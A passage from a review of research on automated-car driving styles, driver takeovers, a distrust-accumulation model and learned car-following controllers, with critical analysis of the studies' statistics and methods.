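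Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, used a similar method and reached the opposite conclusion. They had 15 students drive a 9.6-mile course in a stationary simulator. In a second session, each student rode through parts of the course in four styles: their own, another student's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers changed the scenery and the order of events and smoothed out wobbles in the steering so that nobody would recognise their own driving. They scored each style for defensiveness, using measures such as the gap to the car ahead and the speed in turns.

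The students preferred a style significantly more defensive than their own. They were also poor at recognising their own driving. On each part of the course, between 46% and 67% failed to pick it out, compared with the 75% expected from random guessing among four styles. Yet between 80% and 93% gave their top rating to the style they believed was closest to theirs. Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car that drives the way they think they drive. It is equally possible that people who like a ride then decide it resembles their own driving, and the correlation of 0.86 between the two judgements fits both explanations.

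The preference for defensive driving was weaker than the headline finding suggests. Only nine of the 15 students preferred another style to their own on at least one part of the course, and the other six gave their own style a top rating throughout. The direction of the preference also changed with the situation. Two parts of the course involved following a slower car and then changing lanes to pass it. In one, where another car was approaching fast in the next lane, students wanted a more defensive style than their own. In the other, the average choice was slightly more aggressive than their own, but the difference was not significant. This was partly because the "defensive" car drove less defensively than the average student on that stretch, and several students still chose it. One student complained that a ride left more room than they would have, although the ride was their own driving.

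### Setting or demonstrating the style one wants

A replay limits people to the styles that the researchers prepared. In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026), 14 people adjusted the driving style themselves. Each first drove a motorway route in a moving simulator, then rode while the automation drove and changed settings on a screen, including following distance and how briskly the car accelerated, until the driving felt comfortable.

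The automated driving that people settled on was slower and smoother than their own, stayed closer to the middle of the lane and kept a longer time headway. This was true of both cautious and aggressive drivers. The headway result is the most useful here because people could choose the following distance. The lane position probably reflects the controller, since an automated car holds the centre of a lane better than a person does, whatever settings the person picks. Some of the smoothness may also come from the controller.

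Shah and colleagues add that preferences were often inversely related to manual driving, because a measure of similarity between each person's manual and preferred driving figures was mostly negative. That could happen because nearly everyone preferred a slower, smoother style than their own, and it does not show that the most aggressive drivers wanted the most cautious car.

Vasile, Seitz and colleagues (2023), in *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics*, asked 42 Mercedes-Benz employees from outside the driver-assistance department to drive half of a 71 km motorway route near Stuttgart as usual. On the way back, the participants were asked to drive as they would want a Level 3 car to drive, meaning one they would not have to supervise. The researchers combined top speed, typical time gap, time spent less than a second behind another car and time above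 the speed limit into a score from 0 (very defensive) to 1 (very aggressive). The average score was 0.38 for normal driving and 0.36 on the way back, and the difference was not significant.

This may be weaker evidence that people want their own style than it looks, because they were driving when they demonstrated what they wanted. They could see what was coming and knew when they were about to brake. A passenger doesn't know when the car is about to brake, and people may be unable to act out a preference they only have when someone else is driving.

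Vasile and colleagues then drove the same people over the route in a car that scored about 0.18. A safety driver supervised the car's assistance systems, which the researchers presented as Level 3 automation. People whose own style was close to the car's rated its comfort at 2.26 on a scale from −3 to 3, while those who normally drove more aggressively rated it at 1.83. The two groups felt equally safe. The gap in comfort is small, and the test exaggerates how certain it is, because it compared individual ratings and each person gave dozens.

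When asked afterwards what style they would want in a Level 3 car, 26 of the 42 participants named the one they had just experienced, either alone or along with other styles. But 23 already drove much like the car, so the count doesn't show whether participants wanted their own style or a defensive one.

### How defensive is "defensive"?

*The exploration of autonomous vehicle driving styles* (Yusof, Karjanto and colleagues, 2016) tested preferences in a real car, with a hidden human driver simulating the automation. The passengers included both assertive and defensive drivers, and they experienced a defensive style, an assertive style and one modelled on a light-rail train. They preferred the defensive style, and assertive drivers' preferences did not necessarily match how they drove.

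*Simulating autonomous driving styles* (Karjanto, Md. Yusof and colleagues, 2017) describes how the same group produces the three styles. A display in the car shows the driver the current acceleration and the style it belongs to, and the driver adjusts the acceleration until it matches the intended style. In trials at a junction, a corner and a speed hump, two trained drivers hit the intended range 92 times out of 110.

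In this scheme, the "defensive" style covers the range between light rail and an ordinary driver, so it is not especially cautious, and only the assertive style goes beyond ordinary driving. *Analysis of User's Comfort on Automated Vehicle Riding Simulation* (Mohd Norzam, Karjanto and colleagues, 2022) gives the defensive limits as 1.37 to 2.45 m/s² when speeding up and 1.37 to 3.23 m/s² when braking. According to Karjanto and colleagues, light rail speeds up and brakes at 1.34 m/s², while a typical human driver speeds up at 2.47 m/s² and brakes at 3.27 m/s². People who preferred the defensive style may have wanted the car to accelerate like a normal, moderate driver, which is what human-like driving in the general sense would give them.

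Mohd Norzam and colleagues later drove 30 young Malaysians for about ten minutes in the defensive style and found no difference in comfort between assertive and defensive drivers. This is weak evidence because the sample was too small. They calculated that it had less than a one-in-ten chance of detecting the differences they observed, and that detecting them reliably would have taken between 898 and 9,686 people. Participants also experienced only one style, so the experiment could not show which style they preferred.

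### When drivers could step in

The experiments above measured comfort, ratings or choices, so they cannot show whether drivers take over less when the car's style matches their own. *Drivers trust, acceptance, and takeover behaviors in fully automated vehicles* (Ma and Zhang, 2021) counted takeovers. The researchers screened 89 people with a questionnaire on aggressive driving, dropped the middle third, and recruited 16 aggressive and 16 defensive drivers, aged 18 to 39. In a simulator with no motion, half of each group rode in an aggressive car and half in a defensive one. The car could handle everything it met, but participants had to watch the road and could press a button to take over whenever they liked. Driver and car counted as matching if both were aggressive or both were defensive, and neither car was modeled on any participant's own driving.

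The aggressive car averaged 52 mph where the limit was 45, and the defensive car kept to the limit. Each group had eight people.

| | Aggressive drivers, aggressive car | Aggressive drivers, defensive car | Defensive drivers, aggressive car | Defensive drivers, defensive car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers per person | 2.00 | 2.75 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.88 | 5.00 | 4.75 | 6.13 |
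| Felt safety (0 to 8) | 5.88 | 5.88 | 3.88 | 7.00 |

*Group averages from Ma and Zhang.*

People whose car matched their driving style took control 1.5 times on average, compared with about 2.9 times for people whose car did not. Ma and Zhang report this as a significant effect (p = 0.03) and recommend aligning the car's style with the driver's. The evidence is weaker than that, because their test appears to treat the four stretches of each person's ride as if they came from four different people. The group averages and their standard errors give a difference of about 1.4 takeovers per person with a standard error of about 1.0, which chance could easily produce.

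Much of the result for aggressive drivers also depends on one participant. Two aggressive drivers in the defensive car accounted for 12 takeovers on open, straight road, and one of them made nine. Without that driver, the other seven people in the group averaged at most 1.9 takeovers each, slightly fewer than the aggressive drivers in the aggressive car. The remaining finding is that defensive drivers felt unsafe in the aggressive car and took over more. Aggressive drivers' trust and comfort did not differ significantly between the two cars.

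In the car-following part of the experiment, a slow car ahead braked at one point. The aggressive car used a time-to-collision of 2.5 seconds and braked at 6.1 m/s², while the defensive car used 4.5 seconds and braked at 3.2 m/s². Six of the 16 people in the aggressive car, including two aggressive drivers, took over to slow down, but nobody in the defensive car did. In a traffic jam, five people in the aggressive car and three in the defensive car took over. The numbers are small, but they suggest that braking early and gently when the car ahead slows prevents some takeovers by both kinds of driver. This agrees with Wang and Zhou's road recordings, in which late braking was associated with takeovers.

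On open road, the aggressive drivers mostly wanted to go faster, and in 13 of their 16 takeovers there they drove faster than the car had. The Porsche commuters also intervened mainly because of speed.

Lee, Liu, Domeyer and DinparastDjadid came closest to measuring the same thing, in a study of how willing people are to intervene and how strongly they do so. As Ma and Zhang describe it, people in a simulator without motion rode through intersections in an aggressive, a moderate and a conservative car, and pressed the accelerator or the brake to show how far they trusted it. They trusted the moderate car most. Ma and Zhang take this as support for matching the car's style to the driver's, reasoning that most participants were probably moderate drivers. But Lee and colleagues had not classified anyone's driving, so people may just prefer a car in the middle of the range. Pressing a pedal to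 express distrust is also more like giving a rating than taking over.

### Why the results conflict

Differences in what participants could feel do not explain why the experiments disagree. Simulators seemed a possible cause because someone who cannot feel the car brake may tolerate braking that would be unpleasant on the road. Basu and colleagues point out that a lack of motion can also distort the sense of speed.

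| Experiment | Setting | What people preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Griesche and colleagues | Moving simulator | Mostly their own or a similar style |
| Ma and Zhang | Simulator without motion | A matching style, clearly so only for defensive drivers |
| Vasile and colleagues | Real car | Demonstrated their own style, and found a similar car more comfortable |
| Basu and colleagues | Simulator without motion | More defensive than their own |
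| Yusof and colleagues | Real car | Defensive |
| Shah and colleagues | Moving simulator | More defensive than their own |

Each camp has one experiment of each kind. Motion probably still affects how strong a preference is, and it matters for details that people judge by feel. In Bellem and colleagues' 2018 moving-simulator experiment, summarised by Ma and Zhang, drivers preferred small accelerations and lane changes that they could feel early and that then continued without jerks, which people cannot feel when watching a screen.

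Some of the conflict arises because people misjudge their own driving style. Some say they want a car that drives as they do, then choose a more defensive one. Misjudgement cannot explain Griesche and colleagues' result, because their drivers chose among recordings without having to describe themselves. Vasile and colleagues' drivers also described themselves fairly accurately on a scale from calm to sporty (a rank correlation of 0.49 with measured driving). It is easier for drivers to know that they drive faster than most people than to recognise a particular manoeuvre as their own.

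The overlap between "similar" and "defensive" explains more. Of the 42 Mercedes-Benz employees, 25 scored as defensive or very defensive and only three as aggressive. A defensive car therefore resembles most of these people's own driving, and a researcher could conclude from the same data that they prefer a similar style or a defensive one. Suppose three drivers keep headways of 1.0, 1.6 and 2.2 seconds, and want 1.2, 1.7 and 2.1 seconds from an automated car. Each would choose a replay of their own following over a replay of another driver's, which supports matching. Yet two of the three want a longer gap than they keep, which supports a more defensive style.

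Preferences that drift towards the middle in this way would fit nearly all the results. The DLR drivers liked a style near their own unless their own was extreme. In Hartwich and colleagues' 2018 simulator study, drivers aged 25 to 35 preferred a replay of their own driving, but those aged 65 to 84 preferred the unfamiliar style, which was faster than theirs, so people don't always want a car that drives more defensively than they do.

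People also judge risk differently when they are being driven, which is the most plausible reason why the drift usually goes towards caution. Basu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred lower speeds when they were not in control. A driver who closes up on a lorry before overtaking knows they are about to pull out, but a passenger only sees the lorry getting nearer. The same gap can therefore feel riskier to someone who is not controlling it, which agrees with the risk theory that Varotto applied to takeovers.

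An ACC user, who supervises and can step in, is between a driver and a passenger. No experiment here compares the same people as drivers, as supervisors who can intervene and as passengers who cannot, so it is unknown how much the style a supervising driver prefers differs from their own. In car-following, that difference may also depend on the car ahead. In *Passenger Response to Driving Style in an Autonomous Vehicle*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, the presence and closeness of a lead vehicle changed how strongly passengers' bodies responded to other features of the driving.

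Most of these results concern whether the car drives like a particular person. Few experiments isolate whether people want it to drive like a person at all. *Driving Style* (Oliveira et al., 2019) compared a car that approached junctions cautiously, as a human would (22 people), with one that behaved as if it already knew what was coming (21 people). Trust did not differ significantly between the two groups, but with groups of that size, only a large difference would have shown up.

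### What to copy

A controller that reproduces manual driving will probably suit a moderate driver well enough. It will suit an aggressive driver less well, and copying that driver faithfully may also be dangerous. In Ma and Zhang's study, two aggressive drivers took over from the aggressive car behind the braking vehicle. On average, they came within 1.5 metres of that vehicle, with a time-to-collision of 0.41 seconds. Ma and Zhang advise adjusting the car's style only within a safe range.

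Manual driving is still worth recording because it helps to predict what a driver will want. Käthner and Griesche's formula used it that way, with the smallest benefit on clear roads, where a single well-chosen style already pleased most people. A car-following controller would start from the driver's usual headway, lengthen it if it is short, and check the result against what the driver does while the car is driving. The check could use a setting the driver chooses on a screen, as in Shah and colleagues' simulator, or the driver's interventions, from which some newer controllers learn.

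Drivers can already adjust headway with the gap button, but braking needs a different approach. When the slow car ahead braked in Ma and Zhang's simulator, both kinds of driver took over from the car that responded late, and nobody took over from the one that responded early. In the traffic jam, the early-braking car reduced takeovers but did not end them. Engineers who want fewer takeovers behind slowing traffic have more reason to make every car brake early than to match each car's braking to its owner's.

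## A model of the decision to take over, and a controller trained on it

Training a controller to reduce takeovers requires a rule for when a driver will take over. In their road analysis, Wang and Zhou looked only at the second before each moment. Zhong and colleagues use a rule that covers the whole drive. They assume that the driver notices when the car follows the vehicle ahead differently from how the driver would follow it, that these differences add up, and that the driver takes over once the total is large enough.

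Psychologists call this evidence accumulation and have long used it to explain quick choices, such as judging whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right. *Modeling driver control behavior in both routine and near-accident driving* (Markkula, 2014) applied the idea to steering and pedal use, modelling them as a series of separate adjustments that drivers make once enough sensory evidence has built up. *Accumulating Distrust* (Kamaraj and Lee, 2022) applied it to drivers giving up on automation. In this model, the evidence is the difference between the car's driving and the driver's own, and it accumulates as distrust.

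Kamaraj and Lee tested the model in a simulation without human participants. The simulated driver had a conservative style, the automation was either conservative or aggressive, and the driver either paid attention to it or did not. The automation's style had no significant effect on whether the driver stopped using it, while inattention made the driver more likely to leave it on. In this model, then, matching the automation's style to the driver's does not necessarily reduce takeovers. The effect depends on how large the differences in style are and how quickly drivers react to them. Zhong and colleagues left attention out, so their simulated driver is always watching.

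### How distrust adds up

The model updates a running total E, the driver's accumulated distrust, every tenth of a second:

$$E(t) = E(t-1) + d\,U(t)\,\eta(t) + \alpha\,\varepsilon(t)$$

U is the difference between how the car is following and how the driver would follow at that moment. The drift rate d, which varies between drivers, sets how fast that difference turns into distrust. η is 1 while the automation is driving and 0 after the driver has taken over, so distrust then stops building. ε is random noise, scaled down by α, which Zhong and colleagues set at 0.1. Accumulated distrust, E, starts at E(0), which is higher for someone who distrusts the automation from the outset. The driver takes over when E passes a threshold, Eᵀ, which also varies between drivers.

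The difference U has three parts, with weights that add up to 1:

$$U(t) = w_1\Phi_x(t) + w_2\Phi_v(t) + w_3\Phi_{TTA}(t)$$

The part for spacing is

$$\Phi_x(t) = \frac{|\Delta x_{AV}(t)-\Delta x_{HDV}(t)| - \varphi_x^{min}}{\varphi_x^{max}-\varphi_x^{min}}$$

where Δx_AV is the automated car's distance from the car ahead and Δx_HDV is the distance the driver would have had if they had been driving. The two φ values are the smallest and largest differences on the scale, so the result runs from 0 to 1. Φ_v does the same for the speed relative to the car ahead.

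Φ_TTA measures lateness. It divides the distance left to the destination by the car's current speed and compares the result with the target time. If the car is running late, the excess goes through the same scaling. If it is early, Φ_TTA is zero.

Suppose a driver's weights are 0.5 for spacing, 0.3 for speed and 0.2 for lateness. The car hangs back 6 metres further than the driver would, on a scale that ends at 20, so Φ_x is 0.3. Its relative speed differs by 0.5 m/s on a scale that ends at 5, and it is 2 seconds late on a scale that ends at 20, so the other two parts are both 0.1. U is then 0.15 + 0.03 + 0.02, or 0.2. With a drift rate of 1, the car adds 0.2 to the driver's distrust every tenth of a second. A driver who starts at 5 and has a threshold of 55 takes over after 250 steps, or 25 seconds. If the car halves the difference, the takeover comes at 50 seconds. Without the noise, the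 time to a takeover is

$$T = 0.1\text{ s}\times\frac{E^T - E(0)}{d\,U}$$

If ε has a standard deviation of 1, the noise moves the 25-second takeover in this example by only about 0.8 seconds either way.

The model tracks the hypothetical human-driven car's position separately throughout the drive. If the driver would have braked earlier and dropped back 10 metres, the extra 10 metres keep adding to distrust after both cars return to the same speed, for as long as their gaps to the car ahead differ.

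### Why likeness mostly postpones a takeover

All three parts of U are zero or positive, so each tenth of a second adds some distrust or none. If the car starts to follow exactly as the driver would, the total stops rising, but the driver does not regain any trust. Only the noise can lower the total, whereas in the usual accumulation model of a choice between two options, evidence for either option can move it up or down.

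Any lasting difference therefore ends in a takeover if the drive is long enough. If the car in the example cut the difference to a tenth, the driver would take over after 250 seconds (a little over four minutes). For the same driver to go an hour without taking over, the average difference would have to be less than 1/140 of the original.

This would change if the equation let distrust fade over time. Suppose it fades by 0.5% every tenth of a second, so that half of it is gone after 14 seconds. A steady addition of 0.2 every tenth of a second then pushes the total towards 40, and a driver with a threshold of 55 never takes over. An addition of 0.3 pushes it towards 60, and the driver eventually does. A moderately human-like car could then prevent takeovers indefinitely, and making it more human-like would not reduce them further. Long drives would show which version of the equation is closer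 to the truth, but Zhong and colleagues used drives of about three minutes.

The spacing term also ignores direction, so a gap 6 metres too long adds as much distrust as one 6 metres too short. Shah and colleagues' participants chose a longer headway for the automated car than they kept themselves, so under this model they would have come to distrust a car following at the headway they chose. Modellers could fix this fairly easily by comparing the car's following with how the driver would like it to follow.

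Whether the car is late has little to do with how human-like its driving is. In the training runs, the road is 1,350 metres long and the target time is 68 seconds. Halfway along, a car travelling at 25 m/s needs another 27 seconds and has 34 left, so it is early. If the leader then slows to 15 m/s, the estimated time needed rises to 45 seconds and the car is 11 seconds late. Distrust builds even though a human driver stuck behind the same leader would have been just as late.

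### A deadline, a bonus and 34 takeovers

Zhong and colleagues fitted the model to data from an experiment in a driving simulator at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. The simulator has three screens, a steering wheel and pedals, but does not move. The 48 participants drove on a two-lane highway with roadworks in the left lane, behind a car that slowed down and then sped up again. Each made three drives. They drove the first manually, which established how they followed other cars. In the other two, an automated car followed the leader, once in an aggressive style and once in a conservative one, with the IDM setting the acceleration in both. Participants could switch the automation on or off at any time with a button on the steering wheel.

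The researchers also asked participants to imagine driving to a work meeting and to arrive in under three minutes, and a display showed the time to the destination. Participants received a cash bonus for arriving on time and driving safely. They lost part of it for being late and all of it for crashing or for exceeding 60 mph while driving manually. Someone stuck behind a slow vehicle therefore had a reason to take over other than distrust, and someone worried about speeding had a reason to leave the automation on. The model has a term for lateness but none for the risk of losing the bonus.

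Participants took over 34 times, 19 from the conservative car and 15 from the aggressive one. That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

It is not clear how many drives these takeovers came from. Zhong and colleagues give a takeover probability of 70.83%, which is 34 out of 48 "scenarios". But 48 people each did two automated drives, which makes 96 drives, and 34 out of 96 is 35%. The 48 may be people, 34 of whom took over at least once, or the team may have used only one automated drive from each person. They then excluded four cases because the driver changed lanes after taking over and one because the driver took over while still getting up to speed. They report that this left 29 takeovers in 44 cases, although 48 minus 5 is 43.

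These numbers come from the 2024 version of the paper. The team later published the work in *Transportation Research Part C* as *Human-automated vehicle interactions*. The same headline reduction in takeovers appears in the abstract for a poster with nearly the same title, *Human-Automated Vehicle Interactions*.

The total number of drives matters because it shows how often people were content to leave the automation on. The fitting method compares the times of real and simulated takeovers, and a drive without a takeover has no such time. If the fit used only the 29 takeovers, the simulated drivers take over more readily than the real ones did, so any controller has more takeovers to prevent in the simulation than it would have had in the experiment.

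### What the takeover times can settle

Nobody can observe a driver's drift rate or threshold directly, so Zhong and colleagues estimated them with approximate Bayesian computation. They drew random values from wide ranges, 0 to 2 for the drift rate and 10 to 100 for the threshold, and simulated the distrust of a driver with those values. They kept the values if the simulated takeover came close enough to a real one. The pairs they kept after many draws show which combinations fit the data.

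They draw several conclusions from these sets, but takeover times don't fully support most of them. The surviving values of E(0) were spread almost evenly over their original range, and the team conclude that a driver's initial distrust has little effect on takeovers. The spread could equally mean that the data are too limited to tell, especially since E(0) could not exceed 10 while thresholds could reach 100.

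The drift rate and the threshold rose together, as the formula for T predicts. A driver with a drift rate of 0.5 and a threshold of 30 takes over from the car in the example after 25 seconds, as does the driver with a drift rate of 1 and a threshold of 55. An engineer can learn from takeover times how long a driver will put up with a given difference, but not whether that driver builds up distrust slowly or tolerates a lot of it.

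The three weights have to add up to 1, so when one goes up, the other two together must come down. This makes the weights negatively correlated even if drivers rely on all three equally on average. Zhong and colleagues found strong negative correlations and read them as a sign that drivers rely mainly on one kind of evidence, but negative correlations alone don't show that.

The model can reproduce when people took over, but it has five free parameters and only one number from each takeover to fit them to. The team do not report whether the fitted model predicts takeovers by drivers left out of the fit, or compare it with a simpler model in which the driver reacts to what the car is doing at that moment. Most takeovers came between 30 and 50 seconds into the drive, as the cars recovered from the leader's slowdown. Either accumulated distrust or an immediate reaction to a car that was slow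 to pull away could explain that surge.

It is also unclear whether U measures what drivers notice. The simulator study *Comparing Subjective Similarity of Automated Driving Styles to Objective Distance-Based Similarity* compared people's judgements of how similar two driving styles were with several calculated measures. A plain point-by-point distance, which is close to what U uses, predicted the judgements best, but only while cars were approaching an intersection, not while they were leaving it. If the same is true of car-following, U is least reliable when the car is speeding up again, which is when most of the participants took over.

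The modellers call E "distrust", but they did not use any measurement of trust to fit the model. A later simulator study at the same university, described in UW-Madison's *What were they thinking?*, gives the name some support. Drivers who took over without being asked reported lower trust than those who did not, and they looked more at the control that switches the automation off. But the researchers could not use eye movements and brain activity to predict who would take over. Drivers may also have reported lower trust because they had taken over, since someone who has just done so has a reason to say they did not trust the car.

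### What a takeover does to the cars behind

Zhong and colleagues want fewer takeovers mainly because of how they affect the traffic behind. In their simulator examples, with both the aggressive and the conservative automation, the car slowed sharply when the driver took control and fell behind where it would have been under automation. The change was larger when the driver took over while the car was speeding up again.

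To see how this would affect other traffic, they simulated five human-driven cars behind the participant's. Each was randomly assigned one of four car-following models, with a 70% chance of the generalized force model and a 10% chance each of the IDM and two others. These probabilities came from fitting the models to recordings of American traffic. All the cars started at a steady 26.2 m/s (59 mph). They ran the simulation 3,000 times using the 29 takeovers, both with the takeover and with the automation continuing instead.

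They measured each car's disturbance by squaring the difference between its speed and the steady speed and adding up the squares over time. A car that is 5 m/s below the steady speed for 10 seconds scores 250, as does one that is 10 m/s below it for 2.5 seconds. The takeovers raised the automated car's score considerably, and the score then grew faster from one follower to the next than it did without a takeover.

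How much the slowdown grows along the line depends on the simulated followers, whose models tend to amplify disturbances. The traffic studies are the place to check how far real drivers do the same. The size of the first slowdown is more doubtful. Participants took over by pressing a button, probably with no foot on the accelerator, so the car may have lost speed just because they needed a moment to find the pedal. In many takeovers on real roads, including those near Munich, drivers press the accelerator, which might disturb the traffic behind less or even help to close a gap.

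The model also assumes that the driver never hands control back, whereas the Munich drivers sometimes switched the ACC back on within ten seconds. Because the comparison is with automation that stays on, some of the effect is the difference between the IDM and a human driver, who would have disturbed the traffic even without ever switching the automation on.

### Training the controller

The team then built a controller with deep reinforcement learning. In this method, a neural network chooses an action, receives a score for the result, and gradually changes its choices to raise its total score. Here, the network chooses the car's acceleration every tenth of a second.

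The controller trained in a simulation of three cars. The first car repeats the lead car's speeds from the experiment, the automated car follows it, and a human-driven car follows the automated one. A simulated driver in the automated car accumulates distrust and takes over if that distrust crosses the threshold. The network's inputs are the gaps in front and behind, the relative speeds, and the three weighted parts of U.

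Some of these inputs would be hard to obtain on a road. ACC only has to track the cars ahead, so this controller would need an additional rear-facing sensor. It would also need an estimate of how its driver would be following at that moment. A car-following model supplies this in the simulation, but a real car would have to learn it from the driver's manual driving, as personalised systems do. Each simulated driver used in training combined a following style from the American traffic recordings with a drift rate and threshold from the simulator fit. These came from separate pools, so if people who follow cautiously also lose trust sooner, the simulated drivers do not reflect it.

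With Zhong and colleagues' weights filled in, the score at each step is

$$R = -\left[\,U + 0.75\,\frac{\lVert v - v_E\rVert}{\lVert v_{lead} - v_E\rVert} + 0.5\,\frac{\lVert v_{foll} - v_E\rVert}{\lVert v - v_E\rVert} + P_{gap} + P_{speed}\right]$$

v is the automated car's speed, v_lead and v_foll are the speeds of the cars ahead and behind, and v_E is the steady speed. The double bars stand for the size of a car's deviation from the steady speed, which is the square root of the sum of squares described above. The first ratio is below 1 when the automated car dampens the leader's disturbance, and the second is below 1 when the follower dampens the automated car's. P_gap is 5 if the gap to the car ahead has shrunk to zero, P_speed is 5 if the car reaches 60 mph, and both are otherwise zero. The printed formula uses one weight twice and omits another, but this makes no difference because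 both weights are 0.5.

The score gives stability far more weight than likeness. Suppose U is 0.2, the automated car's deviation is 0.8 times the leader's, and the follower's is 1.2 times the automated car's. The score is then −(0.2 + 0.6 + 0.6) = −1.4, and likeness accounts for only a seventh of it. Halving U improves the score by 0.1, and so does lowering the automated car's deviation from 0.8 to 0.67 times the leader's. The network may therefore have learned mostly to smooth out disturbances, with some adjustment towards human driving. Training a second controller without U in the score would show how much the likeness term contributed, but the team do not report doing this.

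The safety penalty applies only once the gap is zero, so a near miss brings no safety penalty. Later scores are also discounted by a factor of 0.9 for every tenth of a second, so a score 0.7 seconds ahead counts about half as much as one now, and a score 3 seconds ahead about 4% as much. A collision penalty of 5 that is 3 seconds ahead therefore counts for about 0.2, as much as one tenth of a second of unlikeness in the example. The controller may still have braked in good time, because a car that brakes late also departs from human driving and disturbs the follower. But the team did not report the smallest gaps or times to collision, which engineers would need before trying the controller on a road.

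### What "12% fewer" means

The network's scores levelled off after about 20,000 training runs. Zhong and colleagues then stopped training and tested the controller in 2,000 simulated drives, with four more human-driven cars at the back of the line. They compared it with the IDM controller from the simulator experiment and a linear controller they had fitted to recordings of real ACC cars. The linear controller is closer than the IDM to what people drive now. The learned controller had over 12% fewer takeovers than the IDM and over 30% fewer than the linear controller. It also kept the disturbance in the line of cars smaller than either of the others did.

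On those figures, if the linear, ACC-like controller had 100 takeovers, the learned controller would have about 70 and the IDM about 80. The IDM therefore achieves about two-thirds of the learned controller's improvement without any learning or information about the driver. This result supports the general idea that a more human-like car-following rule reduces takeovers in the model, but it is weaker support for the more elaborate learned controller.

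The percentages also depend on when the simulated drive ends, because a driver whose distrust would cross the threshold after that point counts as not taking over. If the drive lasts the target time of 68 seconds, a controller can remove a takeover due at 60 seconds by cutting the difference by 12%. To remove one due at 25 seconds, it would have to cut the difference by 63%, and halving it would not change the count.

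In one of the team's examples, the driver takes over from the linear controller at 24.1 seconds and from the IDM at 47 seconds, but does not take over from the learned controller. In another, the driver takes over from all three, at 29, 37.1 and 41.1 seconds respectively, so the learned controller delays the takeover by four seconds compared with the IDM. The change to manual driving is also smoother, which matters for traffic. On a longer road, some of the takeovers counted as prevented would only be delayed, so a 12% reduction over about a minute does not mean 12% fewer takeovers per hour.

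### The same model trained and graded it

The main weakness of the test is that it used the same distrust model as the training. The network learned to keep U small, and the test counted how often a total made up of U crossed a threshold. The team held back 20% of the driving data and of the fitted parameter values for the test, so the controller faced drivers it had not met in training, but those drivers still took over only for the reasons in the equation. The test shows that the controller learned its task, but it could not have shown that the equation was wrong about why people take over.

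The lead car followed the same speed profile from the experiment in both training and testing. A controller trained 20,000 times behind a leader that always slows in the same way can become very good at handling that one slowdown, but nobody knows how it would perform behind a leader that braked harder, braked twice or left the lane. The comparison with the linear controller is also a problem because no participant used that controller, so the estimate of how they would have reacted to it comes entirely from their reactions to the IDM.

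A more basic difficulty is that the equation leaves out most of the reasons drivers give for taking over. Very few of the Porsche commuters' interventions concerned the distance to the car ahead, and the simulated driver never needs to take an exit or disagrees with a speed limit. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2025), in *Disuse of advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS)*, interviewed drivers of Level 2 cars about why they switch the assistance off or avoid it, and identified nine themes, including trust, the driver's sense of control and knowledge of the system.

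In the simulation the automation never fails, so every takeover that the controller prevents is unnecessary. On a road, a car that brakes late because it has not detected the vehicle ahead also departs from human driving, and the driver's distrust should build up for good reason. The score does not distinguish that failure from a driving style the driver merely dislikes, though it may be possible to add a measure that does. In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026), a Porsche study, neural networks distinguished mandatory from voluntary interventions in recordings of everyday driving.

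No one drove with the learned controller in this work, and Zhong and colleagues say that it needs validation with real-world data. A first check could use the same simulator to run the learned controller and the IDM for a new group of participants, behind several different lead vehicles and without a bonus for arriving on time. If the learned controller did no better than the IDM there, the problem would probably be the distrust model, since the controller had already done what that model required.

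## Simulator trials of controllers that learn from the driver

Zhong and colleagues tested their controller only on simulated drivers. Other teams have used driving simulators to test controllers on the people they had learned from. Some controllers copy how the driver follows other cars when driving manually. Others treat each press of a pedal as a correction and adjust the car's behaviour to match, and some do both.

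These trials count every pedal press as a takeover, so they capture the accelerator overrides that Wang and Zhou's road recordings mostly miss. But most of the trials are very small, and their main percentages depend heavily on the baseline the learned controller was compared with.

### A table of preferred gaps

In *Personalized Car Following for Autonomous Driving with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Zhao, Wang and colleagues built a controller that copies manual driving. Zhong and colleagues wrote the score for their controller themselves, whereas inverse reinforcement learning starts with a record of someone's driving and searches for a score, called the reward, under which that driving would be a sensible choice.

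Here the reward depends only on the car's speed v and its gap g to the car ahead. Zhao and colleagues divide speeds from 0 to 36 m/s and gaps from 0 to 120 metres into steps of 0.5, which gives about 17,500 combinations. The reward is a sum of smooth bumps, each centred on one combination (vᵢ, gᵢ):

$$r(v,g)=\sum_i \alpha_i \exp\left(-\frac{(v-v_i)^2+(g-g_i)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The computer learns the weights αᵢ, which set the height of each bump. The width σ, which the team choose by hand, spreads each bump over neighbouring combinations, so a driver who spends a lot of time at 40 metres also raises the reward at 39 and 41.

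To learn the weights, the team assume that drivers usually, but not always, do what they like best. The probability of any stretch of driving is proportional to e raised to the power of its total reward, so a stretch that scores one point more than another is about 2.7 times as likely. The computer starts with random weights, works out the best way to drive under them and simulates many drives in that style. It then compares how often the simulated car was at each speed and gap with how often the real driver was. It raises the reward for speeds and gaps where the driver spent more time than the simulated car, and lowers it for those where the driver spent less. It repeats this process until the two patterns roughly agree.

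The last step builds a table of the gap with the highest reward at each speed. If the reward at 25 m/s is highest at 40 metres, the entry for that speed is 40 metres, a headway of 1.6 seconds. A standard feedback controller then speeds the car up or slows it down to hold that gap, based on the current error in the gap, the error that has built up over time, and how fast the error is changing.

The reward leaves out the speed of the car ahead, so the table records the following distance a driver prefers but not how the driver reaches it. If two drivers both settle at 40 metres behind a car doing 25 m/s, but one brakes early on the approach and the other late, their tables will be much the same. The settings of the feedback controller will then decide how the car brakes for both, and Zhao and colleagues do not report fitting those settings to the driver. The BMW drivers near Munich complained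 that the car was slow to close up and slow to brake, but this method does not learn how a driver does either.

The learned model also copies drivers imperfectly. When the team played back road recordings from a Lexus in Michigan and California, the model's gap was off by 17%, 52% and 34% in three test stretches, compared with 27%, 71% and 39% for the IDM. The learned table can also include drivers' lapses. One driver's preferred gap in fog had a kink at about 20 m/s, which the team attributed to people not always driving as they would like to.

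### What the 93.4% compares

Four people then tried the controller in 200-second trips on a simulated three-lane motorway, pressing a pedal whenever they felt uncomfortable. Three had earlier driven manually in daylight, at night and in fog, and rode with tables learned from that driving. The fourth had supplied only a short sample of driving, and the computer chose the existing model that fitted it best. For comparison, all four also rode with an IDM controller.

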